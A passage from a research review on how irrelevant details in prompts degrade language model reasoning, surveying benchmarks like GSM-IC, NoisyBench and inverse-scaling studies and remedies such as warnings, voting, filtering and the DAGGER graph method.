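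Corrupted planning would explain an unnecessary subtraction, like the one in the kiwi problem, and perhaps the wrong minus sign in Jessica's program. It explains the soap solution less well, because there the model used 10 months in place of 2. Putting the wrong number in a suitable place looks more like a failure at the later stage, when the model fills in the numbers. Qu and Gomes did not report separate results for that kind of distractor, so these substitutions may have a different cause.

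### Irrelevant rules in logic chains

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (November 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models to see whether a long list of irrelevant facts would defeat even a simple deduction, as it should if the number of such facts were the main problem. Each problem had four rules that formed a chain, such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", with random strings as names. The model was told that the first item was true and had to decide whether the last one was. Each problem also had between 1 and 128 irrelevant rules mixed in, which shared no names with the chain.

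Nine of the models never fell below 95% accuracy, and most of the others stayed accurate until there were 128 distractors. The lowest score was 65%, from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model when given 64 distractors. Reasoning models were not consistently more accurate than the others. Islam and colleagues did not test any closed frontier models.

These distractors were far easier to ignore than the one about Maria's neighbor. A model could start from the given fact, find the rule containing the same name, and repeat this until it reached the end, without considering the other rules. The distractors also contained no numbers to bring into a calculation. The contrast with GSM-DC, where distractors refer to quantities in the solution, suggests that whether a distractor can be confused with relevant information matters more than the amount of irrelevant material. But the two benchmarks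 differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't establish this.

The high scores may also overstate the models' ability. The correct answer was "True" in every problem with only irrelevant rules, so a model that always answered "True" would have scored 100%. Another part of the study makes this a serious concern. Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a middle link in a five-rule chain, and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven models without special reasoning training almost never gave that answer and usually still answered "True". The reasoning models answered "Indeterminate" in 8% to 73% of trials.

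The prompt did not explain when to answer "Indeterminate", so some of these failures may come from unclear instructions. Still, the models followed the chain without using a statement that mattered, just as they had with the irrelevant ones. They may have succeeded with 128 distractors because they recognized that the extra rules were irrelevant, or because they ignored everything outside the chain.

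## Does longer reasoning help a model ignore irrelevant material?

Suppose a model has added Liz's peaches to the apples and reached 16. If it keeps writing, it may recheck the question, which asks only about Elsa and Anna, and correct the answer to 12. But a model that has already reached 12 may also keep writing, return to the unused peaches, and add them.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning models often continue after reaching a correct solution and sometimes revise it into a wrong one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that length alone doesn't improve answers. Extra reasoning helps when it explores relevant alternatives and there is a reliable way to choose between them. Otherwise, it may only amplify a mistake.

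A rough calculation suggests when each effect should win. Suppose that at each step, a model that has left the distractor out takes it up with probability h, and a model that has taken it up drops it with probability c. If a quick answer is distracted with probability p₀, then after k more steps the probability is

$$p_k = p^* + (p_0 - p^*)(1-h-c)^k, \qquad p^* = \frac{h}{h+c}.$$

If h = 2% and c = 18%, p* is 10%. As a model reasons longer, its distraction rate moves towards 10%, falling if its quick answers are distracted 30% of the time and rising if they are never distracted. These numbers are invented, and real steps aren't independent, but longer reasoning should still do the most harm on problems so easy that a quick answer is nearly always right.

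### Counting an apple and an orange

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built problems of that kind. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits you have. They put one to five distractors in between, but the answer is always 2. One set of 2,500 questions used misleading numbers, such as a 46% probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. Another 2,500 used snippets of Python code that suggested other ways of counting.

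The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two main ways. With a set budget, they told the model roughly how many tokens (short pieces of text) to spend on reasoning and that it must use them all. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. With free length, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest and compared accuracy across the ranks. The nine models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. The table shows how accuracy on the misleading numbers changed as reasoning got longer.

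| Model | Set budget | Free length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Worse | Worse |
| o3-mini, o3 | Near-perfect throughout | Near-perfect throughout |
| o4-mini | Slightly better with several distractors | Slightly worse with several distractors |
| Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | Better at first, then level | Worse |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Much worse |

Claude Opus 4 answered nearly every question correctly without reasoning, but only 85 to 90% when it reasoned longest. Given five distractors and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from about 70% in its shortest answers to about 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed steady, possibly in part because it wrote shorter reasoning chains than Opus 4 or R1.

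The Python snippets produced a different pattern. Opus 4 again started near 100% and fell, this time to about 80% with set budgets. The OpenAI models improved with longer reasoning, but they started lower and stayed below Opus 4's lowest accuracy. This fits the rough calculation, in which more steps hurt a model that starts nearly perfect and help one that starts with many mistakes.

In the reasoning chains that Gema and colleagues read, models started working with the distracting numbers, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the numbers. They seemed to be trying to use every piece of information in the prompt. Gema and colleagues point out that this thoroughness may be desirable on other problems.

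In another test, they disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of n share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often recognized the birthday paradox and started solving it instead. With set reasoning budgets, longer reasoning again made Opus 4 and R1 worse. Yet adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because the distractors made the famous puzzle harder to recognize. The imitation view explains this result well, since models responded to familiar wording with the solution they had seen alongside it.

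Many irrelevant statements did no such harm. When Gema and colleagues replaced the number puzzles with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, accuracy never fell by more than about 2 points. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the hardest distractors from GSM-IC, the benchmark that contains Liz's peaches, and none got noticeably worse with longer reasoning. The models' reasoning on those problems stayed under 1,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show what very long reasoning would do.

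Longer reasoning can also change how much weight a model gives to a fact. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict 500 students' grades from their habits. Hours of study had by far the strongest correlation with the real grades (0.73). As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Several other models also got worse, but Qwen3-32B got better. With 8 or 16 solved examples in the prompt, the decline disappeared for every model except o3-mini.

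### Long answers as a symptom

The free-length results don't show that longer reasoning causes errors. Ranking five answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the explanation, but irrelevant material may distract a model early on, causing both the longer answer and the mistake.

The logic puzzles in the same study suggest that this matters. Most included distracting clues, but the largest did not. When no reasoning budget was set, all nine models did worse in their longer answers, and this happened at every puzzle size, including the largest. When budgets were set, the Claude models generally ended up more accurate with longer reasoning, although Opus 4's accuracy fell before it recovered.

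Set budgets are better evidence because the researchers, not the model, chose the length. R1's fall from 70% to 30% appeared only with free length, so it may be due more to confused answers running long than to longer reasoning causing errors. The Claude models' decline on the misleading numbers is more convincing because it appeared with both set budgets and free length. These models still got worse when Gema and colleagues told them they needn't use the whole budget, which makes it less likely that the decline came only from an order to use every token pushing them to find a use for the numbers.

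### Three kinds of added text

Gema and colleagues added a few sentences or snippets to very simple questions. *Lost in the Noise*, published in January 2026, added far longer texts to eleven existing datasets to create NoisyBench. Three of the datasets cover questions about retrieved documents, three cover reasoning, three cover social bias or an AI's attitudes to itself, and two cover tool use in customer service. Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four versions: alone, after random documents, after random chat conversations, and after text written to resemble the task. Most of the added texts are longer than 12,000 tokens.

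All the models tested were reasoning models from 2025. The averages cover all eleven datasets, and the AIME problems come from the 2025 competition.

| Model | Average, alone | Random documents | Random chats | Task-like text | AIME, alone | AIME, task-like text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
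| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 76.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 | 82.7 | 59.3 |

The averages are harmonic means, which give low scores extra weight. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the harmonic mean is

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}.$$

Measured by harmonic mean, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% of its performance with task-like text. Its ordinary average fell from 80.2 to 57.0, a loss of 29%. The two measures differ more for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, the source of the paper's headline loss of 80%. Its harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3, largely because its score on one customer-service dataset dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, which is still a large loss at 45%.

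Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b lost only 3 to 5 points on AIME when given text that resembled the task. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a document on related mathematics can't supply a missing fact. The AIME texts were also much shorter than the others, and they lowered these three models' scores no more than random documents did.

DeepSeek-R1 lost 35 points on the same problems, but only 6 with random documents. The reason is unclear. The competition has only 30 problems, so chance affects the scores more than in most of the other datasets. R1's score of 41.4 is also identical to its score on one of the document datasets with task-like text, so it may be a copying error.

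### Irrelevant or misleading?

The largest losses came from text that may not have been irrelevant. In one printed example, two parents, Noor and Miguel, have refused to sign a school permission slip, and the question is which of them strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is "not enough information". The task-like text added stories about them, and the model's reasoning includes a reference to one in which Noor listens to her husband and accepts his view. If that story counts as evidence, choosing Noor is a defensible inference. The model's reasoning for the version without added text also includes a quoted instruction that each document "advocates for one specific option", which would lead a reader to expect to use the documents.

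This question comes from a dataset on social bias, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.0 on the questions alone, 90.0 after random documents and 60.5 after task-like text. DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.0, 87.0 and 33.7. Most of the loss on this dataset came from the task-like text, which could plausibly change the answer, but random documents can also cause errors. In another example, a model correctly refused to guess whether a lawyer or a bartender had done better at school, but chose the lawyer when it was also shown unrelated encyclopedia text.

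A language model screened the task-like texts to check that they left the answers unchanged. However, the printed screening instructions call each distractor an "incorrect option", as if it were a multiple-choice answer and not a document. The whole filtering step removed only 2.7% of the samples. For the document datasets, the researchers used misleading passages from the original benchmarks, so a model had to choose between conflicting sources. That skill is useful to test, but it differs from ignoring an irrelevant detail such as Liz's peaches. The audit of GSM-NoOp-style problems raised the same doubt about whether the added material was truly irrelevant, though the statements there were much shorter.

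The results with random documents are therefore the cleaner measure of distraction. They show losses of 8 to 25% for the five models in the table.

### Longer chains, more attention

In NoisyBench, models wrote longer reasoning chains and made more mistakes when the added text was more similar to the question. The length of the added text doesn't seem to explain this, because longer added text didn't lead to longer chains. The researchers suggest that models use the extra reasoning to check whether similar text is useful.

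They also repeated the free-length test from Gema and colleagues. Without added text, longer answers were more accurate on some datasets and less accurate on others. With task-like text, longer answers were less accurate on all the datasets they examined. The contrast suggests that longer reasoning may do more harm when task-like text is present, but the earlier objection still applies, since a model that has treated the wrong document as relevant may then write a longer answer.

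Models with a document search and a calculator did better than the same models without tools when given only the questions, but worse once the researchers added distracting text. A tool-using model works in several rounds, so a mistaken idea from one round can shape the next search. The researchers tried to fix this with prompts and further training, with mixed results.

Attention to distractors was far higher in wrong answers than in right ones, but this finding comes from a single small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on the misleading-number problems.

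This doesn't show that attention caused the errors. To write 325 in a calculation, a model has to copy it from the prompt, which usually requires attending to it. High attention could therefore result from the model's choice to use the number. Some distractors may also seem more relevant than others, which could separately increase both attention and errors. A model might even attend closely to a distractor while ruling it out.

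A better test would reduce a model's attention to the distractor and check whether its wrong answers become right. Qu and Gomes came close to this in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* by changing attention heads, but they used Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model.

### Cats at the end of a mathematics problem

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to the end of any mathematics problem. They had GPT-4o write candidates, tested them on the cheaper DeepSeek V3, and checked whether the successful ones also misled R1. They then chose three to test on 225 problems:

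- advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings
- the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives
- a question such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

R1's error rate rose to 1.7 times its usual level with the savings advice and 2.0 times with the suggested answer. It didn't change with the fact about cats (1.0 times), although according to the paper's abstract that sentence more than doubles the chance of an error. The fact about cats raised the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's output to 1.24 times its usual level. The suggested answer is also a bad hint, so it isn't irrelevant in the way the fact about cats is.

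The paper's main figure combines the three sentences. R1 gave a wrong answer with at least one of them on 4.5% of problems, compared with a usual error rate of 1.5%. But three sentences give a model three chances to fail. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of error, whatever the sentence, at least one of three would fail

$$1 - 0.985^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

of the time. Chance could therefore explain nearly all of the combined figure, unless the usual rate already counted a problem as wrong after a single error in its ten runs, which the paper leaves unclear.

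The added sentences also came with longer responses. R1's response was more than twice the original length in 16.2% of cases, compared with 9.9% for o1 and 6.0% for o3-mini. Some of these responses would probably have been longer on a second attempt at the original problem. Most of the answers were still right, so for these early reasoning models, long chains often took more time without reducing accuracy.

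### Distractions in images

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is difficult because they usually differ in many other ways. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, partly solved this by comparing models that answer questions about images with versions of the same models trained to reason. They added a true but irrelevant detail to each of 506 images, and people checked that no edit changed the answer.

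The ordinary Qwen2.5-VL kept 92.1% of its accuracy, while five reasoning versions of it kept between 84.4% and 90.3%. The newer Qwen3-VL kept 98.6% in its ordinary version and 95.3% in its reasoning version. On the same images with blur, noise and similar damage, the reasoning versions were on average slightly more robust than the ordinary ones, so their weakness seems specific to meaningful distractions. But training changed more than the length of the chains, so the comparison doesn't show that length caused this weakness.

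Reasoning models don't always lose more accuracy than other models. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, kept 95.6% of its accuracy, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5 is also from a newer generation, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

GPT-5's output mentioned the added detail 53.4% of the time when its answer was wrong and 9.1% of the time when it was right. Sun and colleagues found the same tendency in every model they tested. As with attention, mentioning the detail may be a sign of the error rather than its cause.

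### Newer models

One experiment by Gupta and colleagues bears on longer reasoning. They published the study in November 2026 but used five small open models from 2024 and 2025. In the experiment, the models had a second task alongside each mathematics problem. Remembering three words didn't affect accuracy, but counting keywords lowered it from 88.3% to 82.2%. Extra work can therefore lower accuracy even when having more to remember doesn't. However, the models had to do the second task, whereas they could have ignored a distractor.

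In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four standard benchmarks. For the main results, they switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

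The averages hid changes in both directions. If one question goes from 80% correct to 60% and another from 40% to 60%, the average stays the same. To catch this, Zhang and colleagues also averaged the size of each change while ignoring its direction:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|,$$

where Δᵢ is the change in accuracy on question i. In the two-question example, instability is 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it was 2.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4, after a correction for chance variation. On the tenth of questions that suffered most, GPT-5.5 lost 10 points on average and GPT-5.4 lost 26.

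Ambiguity doesn't explain these changes. Zhang and colleagues had other models flag unclear questions, and those questions were no more likely than others to change. Different models also changed on different questions. GPT-5.4's new errors on MMLU-Pro were mostly miscalculations. This resembles the soap problem, where a distractor disrupted the working without appearing in it.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort on MMLU-Pro from none to high, the instability shrank but did not disappear. However, made-up words give a model nothing to reason about, while the numbers that misled Claude Opus 4 could be used in a calculation. None of these studies tested a model released in the second half of 2026, so they can't show whether longer reasoning still leads the newest models away from the right answer when a distractor looks useful.

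## Can instructions, examples, repeated sampling or training fix the problem?

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from adding Liz's peaches to the total. A user can also warn the model about irrelevant facts, show it a solved example that contains one, or ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. A developer can filter irrelevant facts out of the problem first, or train the model on problems that contain them. Each method has raised accuracy in at least one study, but most have failed in another.

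### Warnings and worked examples

Shi and colleagues tested the simplest remedies on GSM-IC, their set of school math problems with one irrelevant sentence added to each. They began the prompt with a sentence telling the model to solve grade school math problems, then added, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The first sentence alone made no significant difference, so the improvement came from the second.

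They also added "Liz has 4 peaches" to the worked example about Elsa's and Anna's apples but left its solution unchanged, so the prompt included a solution that ignores a distractor. The table shows results for both remedies and for repeated sampling on code-davinci-002, which has since been retired. Macro accuracy counts only the problems that a method solves in every perturbed version.

| Remedy | Chain-of-thought, micro | Chain-of-thought, macro | Least-to-most, micro | Least-to-most, macro |
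|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 6 | 77.5 | 18 |
| Warning | 77.8 | 15 | 80.6 | 25 |
| Distractor in the exemplar | 76.8 | 14 | 80.7 | 28 |
| Warning and distractor | 78.1 | 17 | 82.8 | 28 |
| Vote among 20 samples | 88.1 | 30 | 93.4 | 45 |

The warning recovered about a quarter of the accuracy that chain-of-thought prompting lost when problems contained distractors. Putting a distractor in the prompt's worked example helped about as much, and using both helped little more than using one. Neither clearly harmed accuracy on problems without distractors. With the warning, accuracy on the GSM8K development set went from 60.3% to 58.8% for chain-of-thought prompting and from 59.8% to 60.3% for least-to-most prompting.

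The warning helped less on text-davinci-003, although OpenAI had trained that model to follow instructions. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.3% with chain-of-thought prompting, but only from 76.3% to 76.7% with least-to-most prompting. On the football passages in DROP, a similar warning added between 1.0 and 2.6 points, depending on the model and method.

The exemplar result counts somewhat against the view that models only imitate solutions they have seen. If they did, an exemplar with a distractor about Liz, a stranger to Elsa and Anna, should help mainly with similar distractors. But chain-of-thought gained more on distractors about a character's relative or neighbor (5.3 points) than on those about strangers (3.6 points), and it gained a little even on off-topic sentences, such as those about shoe sizes (2.0 points). The evidence would be stronger if the distractors had appeared in different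 places. In the exemplar and in every test problem, the irrelevant sentence came just before the question, so the model could have learned to skip whatever was there.

Adding more exemplars is a less reliable fix. Shi and colleagues replaced their single two-step exemplar with four that included longer solutions. Accuracy on the GSM8K development set rose from 60.3% to 66.3%, but on perturbed problems of more than two steps it fell from 70.8% to 69.4%. When the prompt included the warning, the drop was larger, from 76.0% to 70.6%. They attributed this to overfitting. A prompt tuned on problems without irrelevant numbers may lead the model to use every number it is given.

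### Why other studies found little benefit

Mirzadeh and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion using GSM-NoOp, the benchmark that includes the problem about small kiwis. They tried two sets of eight examples. The first set repeated the test problem eight times with different numbers and without the irrelevant remark. For the kiwi problem, the model would be shown the correct calculation eight times and then have to repeat it with new numbers. The second set contained eight different GSM-NoOp problems, each with a solution that left out the irrelevant remark.

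Neither set of examples restored the lost accuracy in the models examined most closely. With examples from other GSM-NoOp problems, Llama 3 8B's accuracy stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly. Both models had initially solved only about 18% of the problems.

The example set without remarks is a poor test of whether a model can learn to ignore irrelevant information, because it contains none. It may even mislead, since a reader who has seen eight versions of a problem with no mention of size could reasonably suppose that the ninth mentions it for a reason. The few weaker models that improved a great deal with this set may have just copied the calculation, which happens to give the right answer.

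The result for the examples with remarks is harder to dismiss. If a model subtracts the small kiwis only because it treats every remark as relevant, eight solutions that ignore such remarks should correct the error. They did not do so for Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, which suggests that these two models, at least, lacked the skill to disregard irrelevant remarks as well as the right assumption about them.

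Mirzadeh and colleagues' disagreement with GSM-IC is partly about what counts as success. The GSM-IC exemplar added 4.4 points to the chain-of-thought score. Mirzadeh and colleagues were looking for recovery from a loss of more than 50 points, and they judged changes against a standard deviation of about 4 points between versions of the benchmark. By those criteria, the GSM-IC gain would look negligible. They also started with eight exemplars in the prompt, compared with one in GSM-IC.

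Their experiment doesn't test their similar claim about fine-tuning, because they didn't train the model to ignore irrelevant information. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems that each had one extra *necessary* condition, and it got slightly better at such problems and worse at problems with two extra conditions.

Exemplars with distractors can also do harm when the problem to be solved has none. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, from May 2026, makes this point with a simple definition. If R is the expected error rate on some kind of problem and D is the set of exemplars, the usefulness of exemplar i is

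$$U_i = R(D \text{ without } i) - R(D).$$

Even a correct example in the prompt can make a model perform worse. The researchers argue that an example containing irrelevant information tends to hurt performance on problems without such information and help on problems with it, because the example changes the model's predictions about what the next problem will look like.

Their mathematics tests used 16 exemplars and only Llama 2 models, which date from 2023. Irrelevant numbers in the exemplars lowered accuracy on simple problems for both the smallest and the largest model. Their logic tests included newer models, used eight exemplars, added distracting facts and shuffled the premises. The table shows accuracy on the hard problems.

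| Model | No exemplars | Clean exemplars | All exemplars perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, perturbed exemplars were slightly worse than none, and they made little difference for the two newest models. Shi and colleagues found no such harm on clean GSM8K problems, but they tested a different model and used one exemplar with a single distractor. The two studies are therefore compatible, and they suggest using perturbed exemplars only where irrelevant facts are likely.

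*Lost in the Noise* reports that prompting rarely helped on NoisyBench, which puts long irrelevant texts before questions of many kinds. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, prompting changed the average score from 35.7 to 34.8 with random documents and from 24.6 to 25.0 with text written to resemble the task. However, the prompt was designed to get models to retrieve and reason over large collections of documents in their input, so it was poorly suited to useless documents. A plain warning like the one in GSM-IC might have done better or worse.

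A warning about irrelevant information may not help the strongest models much, since they lost almost no accuracy without one on the audited problems in the 2026 rerun of GSM-NoOp.

### Voting among twenty solutions

Self-consistency had by far the largest effect on GSM-IC. Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions per problem, which raised chain-of-thought accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. Accuracy on the clean problems rose only from 95% to 96%, so nearly all of this gain came from better resistance to distraction. Zero-shot chain-of-thought gained more, going from 29.0% to 64.3%, but its accuracy on the clean problems also rose, from 44% to 76%.

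The price is twenty solutions instead of one. The method also fails in a particular way. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and every wrong sample gives the same wrong answer, such as 16 for the apples. With m samples, m even and ties broken at random, the vote is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=m/2+1}^{m}\binom{m}{j}p^j(1-p)^{m-j} + \frac{1}{2}\binom{m}{m/2}p^{m/2}(1-p)^{m/2}.$$

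Majority voting over repeated samples raises accuracy when the model is usually right and lowers it when a distractor misleads the model more often than not. With 20 independent samples, a 70% chance of a correct answer per sample rises to about 97%, while a 40% chance falls to about 19%.

This would explain why the macro scores stayed at 30% and 45%. For more than half of the problems, at least one distractor still caused a wrong answer to win the vote. With either chain-of-thought or least-to-most prompting, at least one of the 20 samples was correct for 99.7% of problems. For chain-of-thought, this means the correct answer was sampled but outvoted on about 12% of problems. A better selection method could in principle recover these, though some of the lone correct answers were probably luck, and the method would have to detect a distraction that most of the samples had missed.

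### Removing the irrelevant fact first

Another approach deals with the irrelevant fact before the model starts solving. Wu and colleagues' version, I3C, first picks out the conditions that have little semantic connection to the question, then asks the model to verify whether each one is really irrelevant. It adds the results to the instructions for solving the problem. In the apple problem, the peaches would be a candidate, the model would confirm that they don't matter, and the final prompt would include that finding.

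An extended version also chooses the worked examples for the prompt, favoring problems that its relevance measure rates as most confusing. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from before 2025, it reached 96.0% on a sample of two-step GSM-IC problems and 94.1% on a sample of longer ones, which was 11.7 and 11.1 points above a strong prompt with worked examples. Because this version both filters the problem and chooses its examples, we can't tell from these scores how much the filter contributed.

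A weak connection to the question is also an unreliable sign of irrelevance. In the problem that asks how old Jessica is now, the solution needs the statement that Claire will be 20 in two years, which doesn't mention Jessica. The distractor, about Claire's father, mentions Jessica's age directly. A filter based only on resemblance to the question could flag the needed fact and miss the distractor. The checking step can keep a needed fact that was wrongly flagged, but it examines only flagged statements, so it can't catch a distractor the filter missed. The detail about small kiwis might well be missed this way, because the question is also about kiwis.

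System 2 Attention, which Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar of Meta proposed in 2023, goes further by having the model rewrite the input without the irrelevant parts and then answer from the new version alone. If the rewrite drops the peaches, they can't return in the solution, whereas least-to-most prompting brought the rent back in Lucy's bank problem. But the problem can't be solved if the rewrite drops a necessary fact, such as "Anna has 2 more than Elsa". I3C keeps the original text, so the model can still recover from a wrong judgment about what is relevant, but the irrelevant parts can also still distract it.

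How much deletion a user can tolerate depends on how good the model already is. Let A be its accuracy on clean problems and B its accuracy on perturbed ones. Suppose the filter removes the distractor with probability d and, independently, deletes a needed fact with probability e, which always ruins the answer. Accuracy on perturbed problems is then

$$(1-e)\,[\,dA + (1-d)B\,].$$

With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 scores 95% on clean problems and 72.4% on problems with distractors. A filter that catches 80% of distractors would raise the second score as long as it deletes a needed fact in fewer than about 20% of problems. For a model that scores 97% and 95%, the limit is 1.7%. On clean problems, deletions can only lower accuracy. A filter that was useful in 2023 could therefore make a current model less accurate.

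*Lost in the Noise* tested three ways of managing the model's input in longer texts, which were refining the prompt, keeping notes in an external memory and organizing the material into a playbook. None gave much protection against distractors. They often removed only part of the irrelevant text and sometimes removed information that the task required. These methods use language models to sort the text, and the same distractors can mislead those models too.

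### A graph that marks each quantity

Al Nazi and colleagues leave every quantity in place. In the graphs that their method, DAGGER, has the model write, each entry (or node) has a name, an operation, its inputs and a distractor label. In simplified form, the graph for the apple problem would be:

```
elsa  = 5                  distractor: no
more  = 2                  distractor: no
liz   = 4                  distractor: yes
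anna  = add(elsa, more)    distractor: no
total = add(elsa, anna)    distractor: no    (final result)
```

An interpreter works backwards from the final result and never reaches Liz's peaches. The printed algorithm doesn't read the distractor labels, so if the model labeled the peaches as a distractor but still listed them as an input to the total, the answer would be 16. The label can only help by getting the model to classify information as relevant or irrelevant while it writes.

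Al Nazi and colleagues tested the effect of the relevance labels by training models with and without them. On clean problems from one of their two sources, the labels changed scores by less than a percentage point. On perturbed problems from that source, they raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 2.9 points (39.5% to 42.4%) and that of a 12-billion-parameter model by 5.0 points (60.4% to 65.4%). So models trained on the graph format without labels are still somewhat distracted, and labeling what is relevant reduces that distraction.

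The test problems are in Bangla, a widely spoken language for which there are few such benchmarks. They come from the Bangla versions of two sets of school problems, MGSM and MSVAMP. The 3,685 perturbed problems contain 2.7 distractors each on average, of three types:

- **Related entity.** Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2 and packs the rest in bags of 2. Her sister has 18 lollipops and a store is selling 50.
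- **Orthogonal attribute.** The question is how many miles Pancho walks in a week, and the problem also gives the time each walk takes.
- **Null-effect event.** Lloyd sells eggs, and a friend wanted to buy 3 dozen but didn't.

GPT-4.1 checked that each answer stayed the same, and then one native speaker with mathematical training reviewed the problem. This is more human checking than most such datasets get, though it depends on one person's judgment. The printed examples suggest that some of the source problems were already unclear. In one, translated here, Pancho walks 20 miles a day and "Except for weekends, he walks 10 miles". The expected answer of 120 is correct only if he walks 10 miles on weekend days, which is the opposite of what the sentence means. One reasoning model kept reconsidering this sentence until it reached its output limit.

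The other examples are plain mistakes. Jean can fill 14 bags, but Google's Gemma 3 12B, using chain-of-thought, added the sister's and the store's lollipops and answered 48, even though it correctly identified another distractor as irrelevant. In Lloyd's problem, it worked out the correct weekly income of $294, then subtracted $6 for eggs that the friend never bought.

The standard models lost up to 41 points of accuracy with chain-of-thought, while the reasoning models lost 14 to 20 and produced about five times as much text. The table shows accuracy in percent and average output length in tokens for the larger Gemma model and the better of the two reasoning models.

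| Model and method | MGSM, clean | MGSM, perturbed | MSVAMP, clean | MSVAMP, perturbed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, chain-of-thought | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 | 599 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graph, no training | 60.4 | 47.7 | 74.2 | 61.1 | 316 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graph, trained | 78.4 | 64.0 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 359 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning model | 88.0 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 66.9 | 3,128 |

When problems were perturbed, the trained graph model kept 82% and 85% of its clean accuracy, while the reasoning model kept 80% and 82% and used about nine times as many tokens. The graph model scored 10 points higher than ordinary chains of thought from the same Gemma model on perturbed MGSM problems and 18 points higher on perturbed MSVAMP problems.

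Training had two stages. The model first learned from 3,000 graphs that GPT-4.1 had written and the interpreter had confirmed. It then practiced on 3,000 more questions by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

$$R = 0.5\,\mathbf{1}[\text{valid format}] + 0.5\,\mathbf{1}[\text{graph runs}] + \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}].$$

No one added distractors to the training problems, and those used in the first stage contained only 0.21 each on average, so the resistance to distractors did not come from practice with the kinds used in the test. But the comparison lacks a Gemma model trained on the same questions to write ordinary chains, so some of the gain may come from the extra mathematics practice. Without training, the graph format did better than chain-of-thought on perturbed MSVAMP problems but worse on perturbed MGSM problems. The format also needs a capable model, as the untrained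 4-billion-parameter Gemma solved only 9.9% of the perturbed MGSM problems with it.

Al Nazi and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on perturbed problems, using GPT-4.1 without further training. One of these, Graph-of-Thoughts, explores several lines of reasoning and combines them. It uses about six calls to the model per problem, while the others use one.

| Prompt for GPT-4.1 | MGSM, perturbed | MSVAMP, perturbed |
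|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 64.9 | 63.2 |
| Program | 56.0 | 49.6 |
| Graph-of-Thoughts | 66.8 | 58.6 |
| DAGGER | 69.2 | 65.2 |

Programs came last, although at least 94% of them ran without error. DAGGER came first, but it led chain-of-thought by only 4.3 and 2.0 points, and changing the prompt can shift scores by more than that. On clean English MGSM problems, GPT-4.1 scored from 78.4% to 89.6% depending on the chain-of-thought prompt. DAGGER scored 89.2% on the same problems, almost 11 points above the lowest chain-of-thought score and 0.4 points below the highest.

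### Training on problems with distractors

Yang and colleagues tried the most direct form of training on GSM-DC, their benchmark of artificial problems. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems with no distractors, a few, more, many, or a mixture. The table shows step accuracy (right quantities and right arithmetic) on problems no longer than those in training.

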